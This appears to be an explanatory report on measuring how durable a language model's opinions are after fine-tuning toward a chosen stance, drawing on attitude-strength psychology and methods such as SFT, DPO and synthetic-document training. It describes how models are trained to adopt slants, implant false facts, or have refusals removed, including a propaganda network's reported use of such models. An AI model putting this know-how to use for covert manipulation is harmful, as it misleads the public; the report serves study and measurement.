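# How stable are a language model's stated opinions after fine-tuning toward a chosen stance?

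## Stated opinions and light fine-tuning

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, often take a side when asked about a contested question. A model's developer, or anyone else with access to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), can change that side with a little further training on examples of the desired answers. It is harder to measure how stable the new opinion is.

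In an invented example, a chatbot says it opposes congestion charges, the fees some cities levy on cars entering the centre. A transport company trains it on 200 questions about the charges, each with an answer in favour. When the company asks again, the chatbot says it supports them.

The company checked only one question, and four different things could explain the model's "yes". The model may have picked up a phrase, "a fair price for scarce road space", which it now produces whenever the charge comes up. It may have learned to support the charge when asked directly, but still leave it out when drafting a city transport plan. Training may have shifted its general outlook, so that it now also favours carbon taxes and higher parking fees. Or it may be playing the role of a supporter, and stop as soon as a user argues back.

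Real experiments come very close to this. In one, described in *Propaganda AI* (2025), researchers wrote 100 question-and-answer pairs hostile to a single public figure, mixed in 100 pairs on unrelated subjects, and trained four small open models on the set. Afterwards, the models' answers about that figure were consistently and strongly negative, according to another model's ratings of their tone. The ratings show that the answers changed, but any of the four explanations could account for the change. Social psychologists have a similar difficulty with people, and they use signs such as certainty and resistance to challenge to tell strong attitudes from weak ones.

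### What a stated opinion is

A stated opinion is the position a model expresses when someone asks it about a contested question. Its stance is the direction of that position on one issue, expressed either as support, oppose or neutral, or as a score on a scale.

A language model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Each answer is therefore one sample from a distribution, and the same question can get different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how much the choice of token varies. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, and at higher values it picks less likely tokens more often.

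Suppose the starting model (the model before stance training) opposes the congestion charge in 70 runs out of 100, stays neutral in 20 and supports it in 10. A single run then has a one-in-ten chance of supporting the charge. But a hundred runs at temperature zero will probably all oppose it, and someone who sees only those answers may mistake a fairly loose tendency for a fixed opinion.

The distribution of responses also changes with the wording of the question and the role the prompt assigns. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave 43 models bills, court cases and survey questions, and instructed them to answer as a member of Congress, a Supreme Court justice or a voter. They conclude that a model has "a family of conditional response distributions", one for each combination of role, instructions and other settings, rather than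 a single hidden ideology that can be estimated.

They still find the word "ideology" useful, and define it by behaviour. A model has an ideology in this sense if its answers to repeated political questions show a relatively stable pattern of expressed positions that researchers can place in the same space as the positions of human politicians. Political scientists similarly infer legislators' ideologies from their votes, without direct access to their beliefs. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, were more cautious still. They used "LM opinions" as shorthand, and held that models reflect the opinions of the people who helped make them.

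The behavioural definition deliberately leaves open whether the pattern reflects anything like belief. It also doesn't specify how stable "relatively stable" has to be, or over which prompts. Group loyalty, reputation and the discomfort of contradicting themselves give people reasons to keep their own opinions consistent. Aldahoul and colleagues point out that models face none of these pressures, so any consistency they show is a by-product of their training. Training a model toward a new stance therefore may not change its related opinions, and those opinions may not keep the new stance stable.

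Measured stability depends a good deal on what is measured. With the temperature at zero, the models in that study gave nearly the same answers on repeated runs, with a median score above 0.95 on a standard index of agreement, where 1 is perfect. But that setting removes most of the randomness by design. *PoliticsBench* (2026) took eight models through role-played political scenarios in four stages and scored them from -100 (conservative) to +100 (liberal). No model's average moved more than 8.5 points between the first stage and the last. Yet the scores of one model, xAI's Grok, had a standard deviation of about 31 points, so an average can stay steady while individual answers vary widely. These were also models as their makers released them, so the results don't establish that a stance recently added with 200 examples would be as stable.

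### How training changes the answers

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict how text continues across an enormous number of documents. To do that well, it has to reproduce the many kinds of people who appear in text, with their various opinions. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* explains that when such a model is given a document laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, it fills in the assistant's lines as it would any other character's. Post-training, which includes all training after pretraining, then adjusts how this assistant character responds. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is confident that this account describes an important part of how assistants behave, but less sure that it is complete.

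Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to make the adjustment. The trainer supplies prompts with example answers, and training changes the weights slightly to make each example answer more probable. For a prompt x and an example answer y, it raises log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the model's probability of answering y to x.

Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers, one better and one worse. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions. PPO, the oldest, trains a separate reward model on people's preferences, then trains the language model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. DPO has no separate reward model. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the model. SimPO uses neither a reward model nor a frozen copy. For the congestion charge,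 supervised fine-tuning would show the model only arguments in favour, while preference optimisation would show it an argument on each side and mark the preferred one.

Both methods reward text rather than conviction, so any internal change that makes the favoured text more likely satisfies the training objective. This is why the invented chatbot's "yes" is so hard to interpret. The model could have learned a stock phrase, a habit of answering one type of question, a broad outlook or a role to play.

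Light fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small dataset, from tens of examples to tens of thousands. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for paying customers, sets the minimum at 10 examples, recommends starting with 50 and reports improvements with 50 to 100. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed the service to new customers in May 2026, and remaining customers can start new training jobs only until January 6, 2027. Models with downloadable weights can still be fine-tuned, and most experiments on trained stances use them.

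Many of these experiments also use a shortcut, low-rank adaptation or LoRA. Most of a model's weights sit in large grids of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W untouched and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product it adds on:

W′ = W + γBA

Here γ is a fixed scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. A LoRA of rank 16 (the rank is the width of the thin matrices) instead trains 131,072 numbers, less than one per cent of that total. Because W never changes, removing the addition restores the starting model exactly, which makes it easy to compare with the fine-tuned one.

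Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that on small and medium-sized datasets, LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. This gives some reason to doubt that such a small addition has only a shallow effect. But the comparison measured how well the models predicted text and solved maths problems, so it does not settle whether the two methods leave equally durable opinions. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) tested models after ordinary training tasks such as classification and summarisation, and found that political scores do move. Training Google's Gemma to classify neutral text made only a marginal difference to its score on social questions, but training it to classify politically loaded text shifted that score far too consistently to be chance. The researchers had reasoned that training so few weights should not affect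 a model's politics at all.

### Instruments and a scale

Researchers measure a model's opinions in three main ways. The oldest borrows from opinion polling. Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had put to Americans. They recorded the probability the model gave to each answer letter, setting refusals aside, which gave them the whole distribution at once without collecting replies. They compared this with the distribution of human answers, using a distance that accounts for the order of the options, so "a great deal" counts as closer to "a fair amount" than to "not at all". Researchers still use Pew's questions, for instance in *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), which tests how well models reproduce the opinions of population groups.

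The Political Compass Test is a public online questionnaire of 62 statements. Respondents agree or disagree with each, and their answers place them on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. The test is popular largely because it is quick and gives a position on a map. Both the test and the survey items limit the model to a fixed set of answers, and the results of such questionnaires change too much with format and phrasing.

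Open questions, which the model answers in its own words, are closer to ordinary use. A second language model, the judge, labels the stance of each answer. Bhatia and colleagues drew five answers to each of 550 questions at temperature 0.7 and had OpenAI's GPT-4o assign probabilities for support, neutral and oppose. Averaging these over a topic gives three numbers that describe the model's position. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 by hand and agreed with the judge 92% of the time.

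Judges are less accurate on messier material. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) had models reply to politicians' social media posts and found the judge right on 31 of 35 direct replies and 28 of 35 comments written to accompany a shared post. With samples that small, the true rates could easily be ten points off. An alternative is to train a classifier for the task. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) did this with 1,320 randomly selected answers and checked the classifier against labels by two of the paper's authors. The judge or classifier has to score the starting model too. Random errors make a real shift harder to detect, and a judge's own lean skews the scores of both models.

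*How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) turns such labels into a score by counting a left-leaning answer as -1, a neutral one as 0 and a right-leaning one as +1, then taking the average. For a single policy, the scale can instead run from oppose (-1) to support (+1). The invented starting model, with 70% of its answers opposed, 20% neutral and 10% in favour, scores -0.6. If 10% are opposed, 15% neutral and 75% in favour after training, the score rises to +0.65, a shift of 1.25. Because the maximum score is +1, this model could have moved upward by at most 1.6, so a shift is hard to interpret without the starting score.

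A model that always stays neutral scores 0 on this scale, and so does one that supports the charge half the time and opposes it the other half. The three separate percentages are worth keeping because they distinguish these two cases. Positions can also cancel out across topics. Aldahoul and colleagues found that models that look moderate overall often hold strongly partisan positions that offset each other.

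Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 both to write the training answers and to score the results, and they recognised that the trained models might only have learned stock phrases that GPT-4 labels as partisan. They therefore compared GPT-4's labels with those of three people and two other models. They also gave the trained models the Political Compass Test, which uses agree-or-disagree items, so phrasing doesn't affect the score. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same question set alongside the Political Compass and another ideology test.

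### Who trains a stance, and why

Developers fine-tune models toward chosen stances as part of giving an assistant its character. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude to converse warmly and to have what the company regards as good character, and having a character includes having views. A developer will usually want those views to stay the same even when a user tries hard to change them.

Firms adapt models built by others. In 2025, for example, the search company Perplexity further trained DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, to remove what Perplexity's *R1 1776* model card calls Chinese Communist Party censorship. This was a large job for light fine-tuning, with about 300 censored subjects and 40,000 user prompts, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. Perplexity used more than 1,000 examples to test whether the new model still dodged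 sensitive questions, and also tested whether it could still do mathematics. Neither test measured whether the new answers hold up when a user disputes them or when another firm trains the model for something else.

Researchers who simulate the public need a model that can give the answers of many groups, so they don't want fine-tuning to give it one fixed stance. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained models on 70,000 pairings of a population group with its survey responses, and cut the gap between predicted and real answers by up to 46%. Other researchers fine-tune models toward political leanings to test how easily it can be done. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025), in *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, moved three models to positions ranging from progressive left to conservative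 right, and found that explicit instructions in the prompt added only minor refinements to the effect of fine-tuning.

Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) traces more than 300 fake news and political websites to a covert Russian influence network. The security firm's analysts think the network probably writes its articles with two "uncensored" versions of Meta's Llama 3, which it runs on its own machines. Removing a model's refusals is different from giving it a stance, and an operator can get slanted articles from an uncensored model just by asking. But Recorded Future's *Inside the CopyCop Playbook* describes the network's models as fine-tuned on Russian state media. Such an operation needs the slant to appear in rewritten news stories, where no one has asked for an opinion, so what the model says about its own politics hardly matters.

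## What makes an attitude strong, and how to measure it in a model

In 1935 the psychologist Gordon Allport wrote that attitudes determine what each person sees, hears, thinks and does. By 1969 another psychologist, Wicker, had concluded that they predict behaviour poorly. *Theoretical and Empirical Implications of Attitude Strength* (Miller and Peterson, 2004) traces how researchers then began to study the strength of attitudes, asking which attitudes predict behaviour rather than whether attitudes do so in general.

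In 1995, Jon Krosnick and Richard Petty defined a strong attitude as one that is durable and has an impact, and this became the standard definition. A durable attitude persists over time and resists attempts to change it. An attitude has an impact when it affects how a person takes in information and guides what the person does.

Certainty, importance and knowledge tend to accompany strength and help predict it, but they are not part of this definition. *Attitude strength* (Luttrell and Sawicki, 2020) separates such predictors from the defining features. A voter may feel certain about congestion charges and still change sides after one good conversation. Similarly, an emphatic "yes" from the invented chatbot is at most a reason to expect resistance, which we can test only by trying to change its answer.

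Persistence and resistance, both defining features of a strong attitude, need separate tests because an attitude can have one without the other. *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* (2014), a review of research on certainty, notes that attitudes nobody attacks may fade at different rates, and that attitudes that have lasted equally well may differ in how well they withstand a first attack.

*Emerging perspectives on the structure and function of attitude strength* (Eaton, Majka and Visser, 2008) treats an attitude's strength as independent of its extremity, which is its distance from neutral. In a 2002 experiment by Tormala and Petty, participants argued against a message that the experimenters described as either strong or weak, though everyone received the same one. Nobody moved toward the message, but participants who believed they had resisted strong arguments became more certain of their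 original view than those who believed the arguments were weak. A scale from oppose to support would have missed this difference in certainty. Extreme attitudes do tend to be stronger, so an extreme score is some evidence of strength, but it can't replace a test of strength.

### Why one score for strength is not enough

If certainty, importance and knowledge all measured the same underlying thing, a researcher could average them into a single score. To test whether they do, psychologists have used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying factors that would explain the correlations among many measures. They have reached opposite conclusions from the same data.

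Eaton and colleagues describe a 1998 study by Visser, a co-author, of attitudes to capital punishment and abortion. An exploratory analysis, which derives factors from the data, put importance, knowledge and amount of thought in one group, and certainty, extremity and the agreement between feelings and beliefs in another. Visser then ran a confirmatory analysis, which tests a structure chosen in advance. A model that treated importance and knowledge as one factor fitted badly, with errors of 0.37 and 0.39 on an index where 0.06 or less is acceptable. Treating them as separate factors reduced the errors to 0.03 and 0.06.

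Eaton and colleagues concluded that more factor analysis would not end the dispute, so they looked instead at whether the attributes have the same causes and consequences, and found that they often don't. People who were certain of a policy view were less likely to find candidates other than their own acceptable, while importance made no difference. Certainty and importance were both associated with intending to vote, but only importance predicted who actually voted. Miller and Peterson add that causes can differ too, since heavy media coverage of global warming made people's attitudes on it more important to them but no more certain.

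Different attributes of strength are also linked to different ways of defending an attitude. *Attitude Strength and Resistance Processes* (1995) found that people more committed to their position judged evidence more selectively and became more polarised. Those whose attitude was more embedded in their values, knowledge and sense of self sought out more information. So people may still be open to new information about an attitude that is tied to many of their other beliefs.

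Measures of attitude strength also differ in whether they use what people report about their attitudes or what their answers reveal. Asking "How certain are you?" gives what the psychologist John Bassili called a meta-attitudinal measure, which is the person's own assessment. An operative measure comes from the process of answering, such as how long a reply takes. Bassili found that operative measures better predicted stability and resistance to counterarguments. Holbrook and Krosnick later found that the two kinds were virtually uncorrelated, even when they were supposed to capture the same attribute, and that each predicted different outcomes. Miller and Peterson report, however, that the two kinds agree moderately on ambivalence. A more recent review, *Attitude Strength* (2023), concludes that researchers can measure every strength property both ways and that both are useful.

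*Consumer Conviction and Commitment* holds that certainty has no objective measure, because it is a person's judgement that their own attitude is correct. Political scientists have used one anyway. To estimate how unsure each voter was about a candidate's positions, Alvarez averaged, over several issues, the squared distance between the voter's placement of the candidate and the average placement. This spread served as a proxy for uncertainty, so voters did not have to report how unsure they were. A similar spread is easy to get from a language model by asking it the same question hundreds of times.

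### When certainty weakens an attitude

*A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (Clarkson, Tormala and Rucker, 2008) proposes that certainty amplifies whatever an attitude already tends to do. Psychologists had long thought that certainty made any attitude more resistant to persuasion. Under the 2008 proposal, it would do so for a one-sided attitude, which already tends to resist. But an ambivalent attitude, which combines positive and negative reactions to the same thing, tends to give way to persuasion, and certainty would make it even easier to change.

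*An Amplification Perspective on Attitude Certainty* (Tormala and Clarkson, 2009) describes three experiments on how certainty affects attitude change. In the first, participants read either one-sided or mixed information about a person, from a source with high or low credibility, which raised or lowered their certainty. They then read a persuasive message about the same person. The less certain participants changed their attitudes more than the more certain ones when the initial information was one-sided, but less when it was mixed. The second experiment found the same reversal with reviews of a new department store.

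The third experiment raised or lowered certainty in a different way, with a task that primed confidence or doubt, and asked participants how likely they were to shop at the store. Greater certainty brought intentions closer to attitudes when the reviews agreed and pushed them further apart when the reviews conflicted. In all three experiments, participants had only just formed their attitudes, and the third measured intentions rather than actual shopping.

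Luttrell, Petty and Briñol (2020), in *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability*, looked for the same pattern in opinions people had probably held for years. They used a telephone survey that asked registered voters in Florida about abortion in early 1999 and again that June. Of the 418 people who gave a position both times, 104 changed their answer. Among voters with few mixed feelings, each extra point on a five-point certainty scale went with about 31% lower odds of a changed answer. Among voters with many mixed feelings, the odds of a changed answer rose slightly with certainty, but by too little to distinguish from chance. In three earlier studies of students by the same researchers, on organic food, alcohol and the politician Mitt Romney, greater certainty had clearly gone with less stable opinions among those with many mixed feelings.

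Luttrell and colleagues' explanation is that people with mixed views think of reasons in favour on one day and reasons against on another, and certainty leads them to trust whichever reasons they thought of. Certainty interacted with having mixed reactions, but the interaction disappeared when the researchers asked instead about feeling "torn" over those reactions.

Researchers can also measure ambivalence without asking about it. One formula, which Miller and Peterson describe, starts from the things a voter likes and dislikes about a candidate:

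ambivalence = (likes + dislikes) / 2 − |likes − dislikes|

A voter with four likes and four dislikes scores 4. One with eight likes and no dislikes scores −4, though both have eight reactions.

### Answers with no attitude behind them

An unstable answer may also have no attitude behind it. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, used interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions over four years, usually about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance.

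Converse explained the result with a "black and white" model of the public, in which some people have a fixed opinion on an issue and the rest answer at random. Suppose 30 people in 100 have a fixed opinion and the other 70 toss a coin. About 35 of the coin-tossers will repeat their previous answer, so about 65 people in 100 will look consistent.

Converse's model also predicts that people's answers in the first interview should predict their answers in the third as well as those in the second do. People with fixed opinions never move, and people who answer at random are just as random after two years as after four. If opinions drifted gradually, the second interview would be the better predictor because less time has passed. The two interviews did predict the third equally well. The model fitted almost perfectly on one question, about the roles of government and private business in areas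 such as housing and electric power. It fitted other questions somewhat less well, which Converse attributed to a small group of people who had really changed their minds.

Political scientists came to call such random answers nonattitudes, and they still argue about how common they are. Converse checked whether bad questions were to blame by picking out people who had raised an issue unprompted elsewhere in their interviews. They answered the same questions much more consistently. The political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman offer another explanation, that people hold reasons on both sides of an issue and build an answer from those that come to mind first. Koriat and Adiv (2011) also study attitudes as judgements that people construct when asked. They note that such accounts must explain why most attitudes rarely change in daily life, yet experimenters can change them quite easily.

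Language models will usually produce a position on almost anything, so a single answer is little evidence of an attitude. Even if a model supports congestion charges all three times it is asked, that is still little evidence, because choosing at random between support and opposition would give three matching answers one time in four. With ten answers, the chance that all of them match falls to about one in 500. Repeating the question is only a useful test at a temperature above zero.

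If the answers vary, the pattern can help separate Converse's explanation from Zaller and Feldman's. When each wording reliably produces its own answer, the wording probably changes which considerations affect the answer, as Zaller and Feldman propose. The model looks more like Converse's coin-tosser if its answers vary as much when one wording is repeated as they do across wordings. Neither pattern shows whether the model feels conflicted.

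### Centrality and belief networks

Converse also gave an influential account of what he called constraint, which binds the ideas in a belief system together. Constraint has a static form, in which knowing one of a person's opinions helps to predict the others, and a dynamic form, in which a change in one opinion forces changes in others.

An opinion is more central than another if a person keeps it when the two conflict. Converse imagined a voter who favours a policy and supports a party that favours it too. If the party switches sides, the voter can give up the policy or turn against the party, and the attitude they keep is the more central one. A central belief should also be more stable, and in the interviews party loyalty was far more stable than any opinion on policy.

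Opinions can have static constraint, meaning that they fit together, without dynamic constraint, meaning that a change in one changes the others. Coppock and Green (2022) found no dynamic constraint among the opinions of political elites, even though those opinions fit together well. Their experiment suggests that these opinions may fit together partly because other people are more likely to scold elites for taking inconsistent positions.

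Researchers have more recently represented these connections as networks. *A Network Perspective on Attitude Strength* (2017) used American election surveys from 1980 to 2012, with 18,795 respondents, to study attitudes to presidential candidates. Attitudes with more tightly connected networks were more stable and had more effect on behaviour. People more interested in politics had more connected networks.

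Finding the central belief in such a network has been harder. *Measuring the Influence of Beliefs in Belief Networks* (Tomašević, 2021) mapped trust and satisfaction with government in 29 European countries. Each point in these networks is a belief, and each link is the correlation between two beliefs that remains after accounting for the others. The usual measures of centrality are based on a belief's links or the paths between beliefs, and earlier studies had found them unstable or hard to replicate. Tomašević used a measure modelled on gravity. It removes the least connected beliefs layer by layer and assigns the greatest "mass" to those removed last. A belief's influence is the sum of its pulls on nearby beliefs. Beliefs about a given area of government tended to be more influential in countries that performed worse in that area.

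These networks come from comparing many people at a single point in time. A link between trust in parliament and trust in the police means that people who have one tend to have the other. It does not show whether someone who stopped trusting parliament would also lose trust in the police. A researcher can test this kind of effect in a language model by changing one opinion through training and then asking about the others.

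### Four measures for a model

This report proposes the four measures below, which are not established instruments. They adapt the psychology of attitude strength to a model's opinions on contested questions. All four use the labels oppose, neutral and support, and three also use the average score, which runs from −1 to +1. Belief depth is a parallel framework for factual claims that researchers implant in models.

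**Certainty** is the concentration of a model's answers across repeated samples and different wordings:

certainty = 1 − H / log 3, where H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over the shares p of the three labels, and a label that never occurs adds nothing to it. H is the entropy of the answers, which is highest, at log 3, when all three labels are equally common. Certainty is then 0. If every answer has the same label, it is 1. Here are the results for the invented chatbot and two other cases:

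| Answers | Oppose | Neutral | Support | Score | Certainty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chatbot before training | 70% | 20% | 10% | −0.60 | 0.27 |
| Chatbot after training | 10% | 15% | 75% | +0.65 | 0.33 |
| Always neutral | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Evenly divided | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.00 | 0.37 |

Training moved the chatbot from clear opposition to clear support but barely changed its certainty. The always-neutral model has no extremity and the highest possible certainty.

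Certainty has to be calculated from the answers to all the wordings pooled together. If a model always supports the charge under one wording and always opposes it under another, its certainty is 1 within each wording but 0.37 across both, and only the pooled figure shows the inconsistency. The number of answers also matters, because a single answer always gives a certainty of 1. The formula ignores the order of the labels, so a model divided between support and neutral gets the same certainty as one divided between support and oppose. Reports should therefore include the percentage of answers for each label alongside the certainty.

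The amplification experiments reveal a problem with this measure. People can be certain of a mixed attitude, for example after weighing both sides and deciding that each has merit, but a model whose answers are split between support and oppose automatically scores low on certainty. To find the equivalent of a confident, mixed attitude, a researcher has to examine the arguments within each answer. A model may always support the charge but list four arguments for it and four against every time, and the formula for likes and dislikes can score those arguments. Experiments on models are needed to test whether certainty predicts resistance in them, either alone or together with such a measure of ambivalence.

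**Centrality** is the movement of other opinions relative to the trained one:

centrality = mean shift on untrained topics / shift on the trained topic

Suppose training moves a model's stance on congestion charges from −0.5 to +0.5, a shift of 1.0. Its scores on carbon taxes and parking fees rise by 0.4 and 0.3, and its score on cycle lanes falls by 0.1. The mean shift on the other three topics is 0.2, so centrality is 0.2.

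The choice of topics can easily change this result, so the researcher should choose them before training. The researcher also has to decide which direction on each topic agrees with the trained stance, or related shifts with opposite signs may cancel out. A topic that already scores +0.9 has little room to rise, so it will make centrality look low.

The ratio measures how much changing one opinion changes others, which is only part of what Converse meant by centrality. In the example of the party that switches sides, the central belief is the one that doesn't change. To test this in a model, a researcher would also fine-tune it on the other topics and measure how far its stance on congestion charges moves. If training on carbon taxes shifts that stance a lot, but training on congestion charges hardly shifts the stance on carbon taxes, then carbon taxes are the more central topic.

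**Resistance** and **persistence** use the same formula, the share of the trained shift that survives:

retention = (stance after challenge − starting stance) / (trained stance − starting stance)

The challenge in a test of resistance is an argument, pressure or a contrary instruction within a conversation, while in a test of persistence it is later training on something unrelated. If a user argues against the charge with the model trained from −0.5 to +0.5, and the model's average score falls to 0.0, retention is (0.0 + 0.5) / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, so half of the trained shift remains. If another firm then trains the model on customer-service transcripts and it scores +0.3 in fresh conversations, retention is 0.8, and the stance would be more persistent than resistant.

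A retention of 0 means the model has returned to its starting stance. A negative value means it has moved past that stance, and a value above 1 means the challenge has strengthened the trained stance. The ratio is unreliable when training shifts the stance only slightly. With 100 independent answers before training and 100 after, the chatbot's measured shift has a standard error of about 0.09, so the ratio could take almost any value when the shift is 0.1.

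The starting model should get the same challenge. Suppose the user's argument also moves the starting model from −0.5 to −0.8. The two models were 1.0 apart before the argument and are 0.8 apart after it. Some of the trained model's fall may then reflect a general tendency to go along with users rather than a weakness in the new stance. The test should also include more than one kind of challenge, because the review *Attitude Strength* found that, in people, some persuasion techniques may work better on strong attitudes than on weak ones.

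The remaining part of Krosnick and Petty's definition, influence on behaviour, depends too much on the task to be measured with one formula. For the chatbot, a simple measure would be how often it includes a congestion charge in a city transport plan when nobody has mentioned one.

### Where the comparison with people fails

Psychologists can measure how stable an attitude is by waiting and asking again. Between their two interviews, the Florida voters had several months of news and conversation to reconsider. A model's weights stay the same until someone trains it again, so repeating a test after a year in storage wouldn't measure how durable its answers are. Some assistants carry notes from one conversation to the next, but the model receives these as extra text in its prompt, and its weights don't change.

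For a model, "time" has to mean either further turns of a conversation or further training. A person who loses an argument may stay persuaded afterward, but a model that changes its stated opinion during a conversation returns to its trained stance in the next one, because the argument didn't change its weights. Further training does change the weights, so its effect lasts across conversations.

Self-reports of certainty are a bigger problem. If the 200 training examples keep using the phrase "I am convinced", the trained chatbot will probably use it too, just as it learned to argue for the charge. A developer could produce a model that claims to be 95% sure but changes its answer at the first objection, or one that hedges constantly but never changes its answer. People's reports of certainty are also imperfect, but they predict some of their later behavior. We can't assume that a model's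 reports do, since it may have learned the wording along with the opinion. Stated confidence is worth recording separately from the concentration of answers, as psychologists do with meta-attitudinal and operative measures.

A judge model's rating of how certain an answer sounds doesn't show whether the chatbot would give the same answer when the question changes. In *From Traces to Measures*, Simons, Wong and colleagues (2024) had language models rate the certainty, importance and moral conviction that people expressed in tweets. They adapted several prompts for each property from psychological questionnaires, and recommend this over using a single prompt. The ratings agreed well with one another but only partly passed tests of whether they measured the intended property. A judge could be just as consistent when all it is rating is a chatbot's forceful tone.

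## How training installs a stance

All four measures start from a shift that training produced, so they depend on what the training rewarded. The transport company could have trained its chatbot on example answers, on pairs of better and worse answers, or on articles that assume congestion charges have merit, and each would give the model something different to imitate.

### Example answers

Supervised fine-tuning minimises this loss for each example:

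L = −Σ log π(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the question and yᵢ is the i-th token of the example answer. At each position, the model receives the question and the example answer up to that point, and the loss depends on the probability it gives to the token that comes next in the example. The loss reaches zero only if every token gets a probability of 1. Trainers usually leave the question's tokens out of the sum, so the model learns to write answers and not questions.

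Training weights every token of the answer equally. If half the examples open with "Great question", training makes that opening more likely, just as it makes the arguments for the stance more likely. The model therefore learns to imitate the examples' length, tone and layout along with the stance, and these can change the training's effect. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on slanted economics answers in dry academic prose, then on the same content in the usual ChatGPT style, and the chattier version had weaker effects on other topics.

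The example answers usually come from another model. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each of about 6,000 questions, and told it to avoid overt political labels. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes a less direct method, context distillation. The researchers gave a model written rules and had it answer questions the rules applied to. They kept the answers that followed the rules, then trained on the questions and answers with the rules removed. The company could do the same by instructing a model to argue for congestion charges and training its chatbot on the results without the instruction. The chatbot would then be imitating a model playing a supporter, which makes it especially hard to tell whether it is expressing an opinion or playing a role.

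### Preference pairs

DPO, the preference method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, minimises the average of this loss over all pairs:

L = −log σ( β log [π(y₊ | x) / π_ref(y₊ | x)] − β log [π(y₋ | x) / π_ref(y₋ | x)] )

- y₊ is the better answer (for the company, the one in favour of the charge) and y₋ the worse one.
- π is the model in training and π_ref is the frozen copy of the model from before this training. A ratio above 1 means training has made that answer more likely.
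- β controls how strongly the frozen copy holds the model back.
- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference between the two terms into a number from 0 to 1, which stands for the probability that a person would prefer y₊.

Before training, both ratios are 1, so their logarithms are 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the answer in favour and halves that of the answer against. If β is 0.1, a common setting, the difference between the terms is only 0.14 and the loss drops to 0.63, so training still strongly favours further change. For σ to reach 0.9, the odds of the answer in favour over the answer against must grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion, but if the answer in favour is 100 tokens long, raising the probability of each token by about 25% is enough. With β at 1, the odds would only have to grow ninefold. A small β therefore lets the model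 move further from where it began.

The formula comes from an older objective, which maximises a reward r minus β times a penalty for moving away from π_ref. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π* / π_ref) + β log Z(x). In the standard Bradley–Terry model of preferences, the probability that someone prefers y₊ is σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)). Z depends only on the question, so it cancels in the subtraction, which leaves the DPO formula. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the penalty remains implicitly, through the frozen copy.

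Rafailov and colleagues also show that each training step gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly. When they removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

The loss depends only on a difference, so it can fall when the answer against the charge becomes less likely, even if the answer in favour becomes no more likely. A chatbot trained this way might learn to avoid criticising the charge without learning to argue for it. The two answers also have to disagree about the charge. If both support it and one is more polite, the chatbot will mostly learn to be polite.

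### Synthetic documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning trains the model on whole documents. The loss has the same form as in pretraining and covers every token instead of only an answer. The model learns to imitate writing that treats the charge's merits as widely accepted, such as a council report that lists the charge among the sensible ways to cut traffic. The documents contain no questions and no assistant giving an opinion, so the model has to apply the idea to conversation on its own.

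In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this method to implant false facts, which often persisted despite arguments against them. They first wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world where the claim is true. A language model then listed types of document that might exist in that world, proposed ideas for each, wrote the documents, and criticised and revised them. The researchers put a short tag at the start of each document and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these precautions, the trained model too often mentioned the implanted fact when answering unrelated questions.

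Whether the documents were consistent with the invented world and stated the claim directly mattered more than how realistic they looked. Training on conversations between a user and an assistant also worked well, so the document format may not be essential. The method costs about $80 for 40,000 documents.

A factual claim can have political content without being a stance. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) trained models on documents falsely claiming that Kansas voters had accepted an abortion ban. A model can learn this claim and still either support or oppose abortion rights.

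To instil values, researchers commonly break one written specification into separate target values and generate many documents for each, according to *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026). The paper also cites evidence that examples work better when they explain why a response is right than when they only show the right action.

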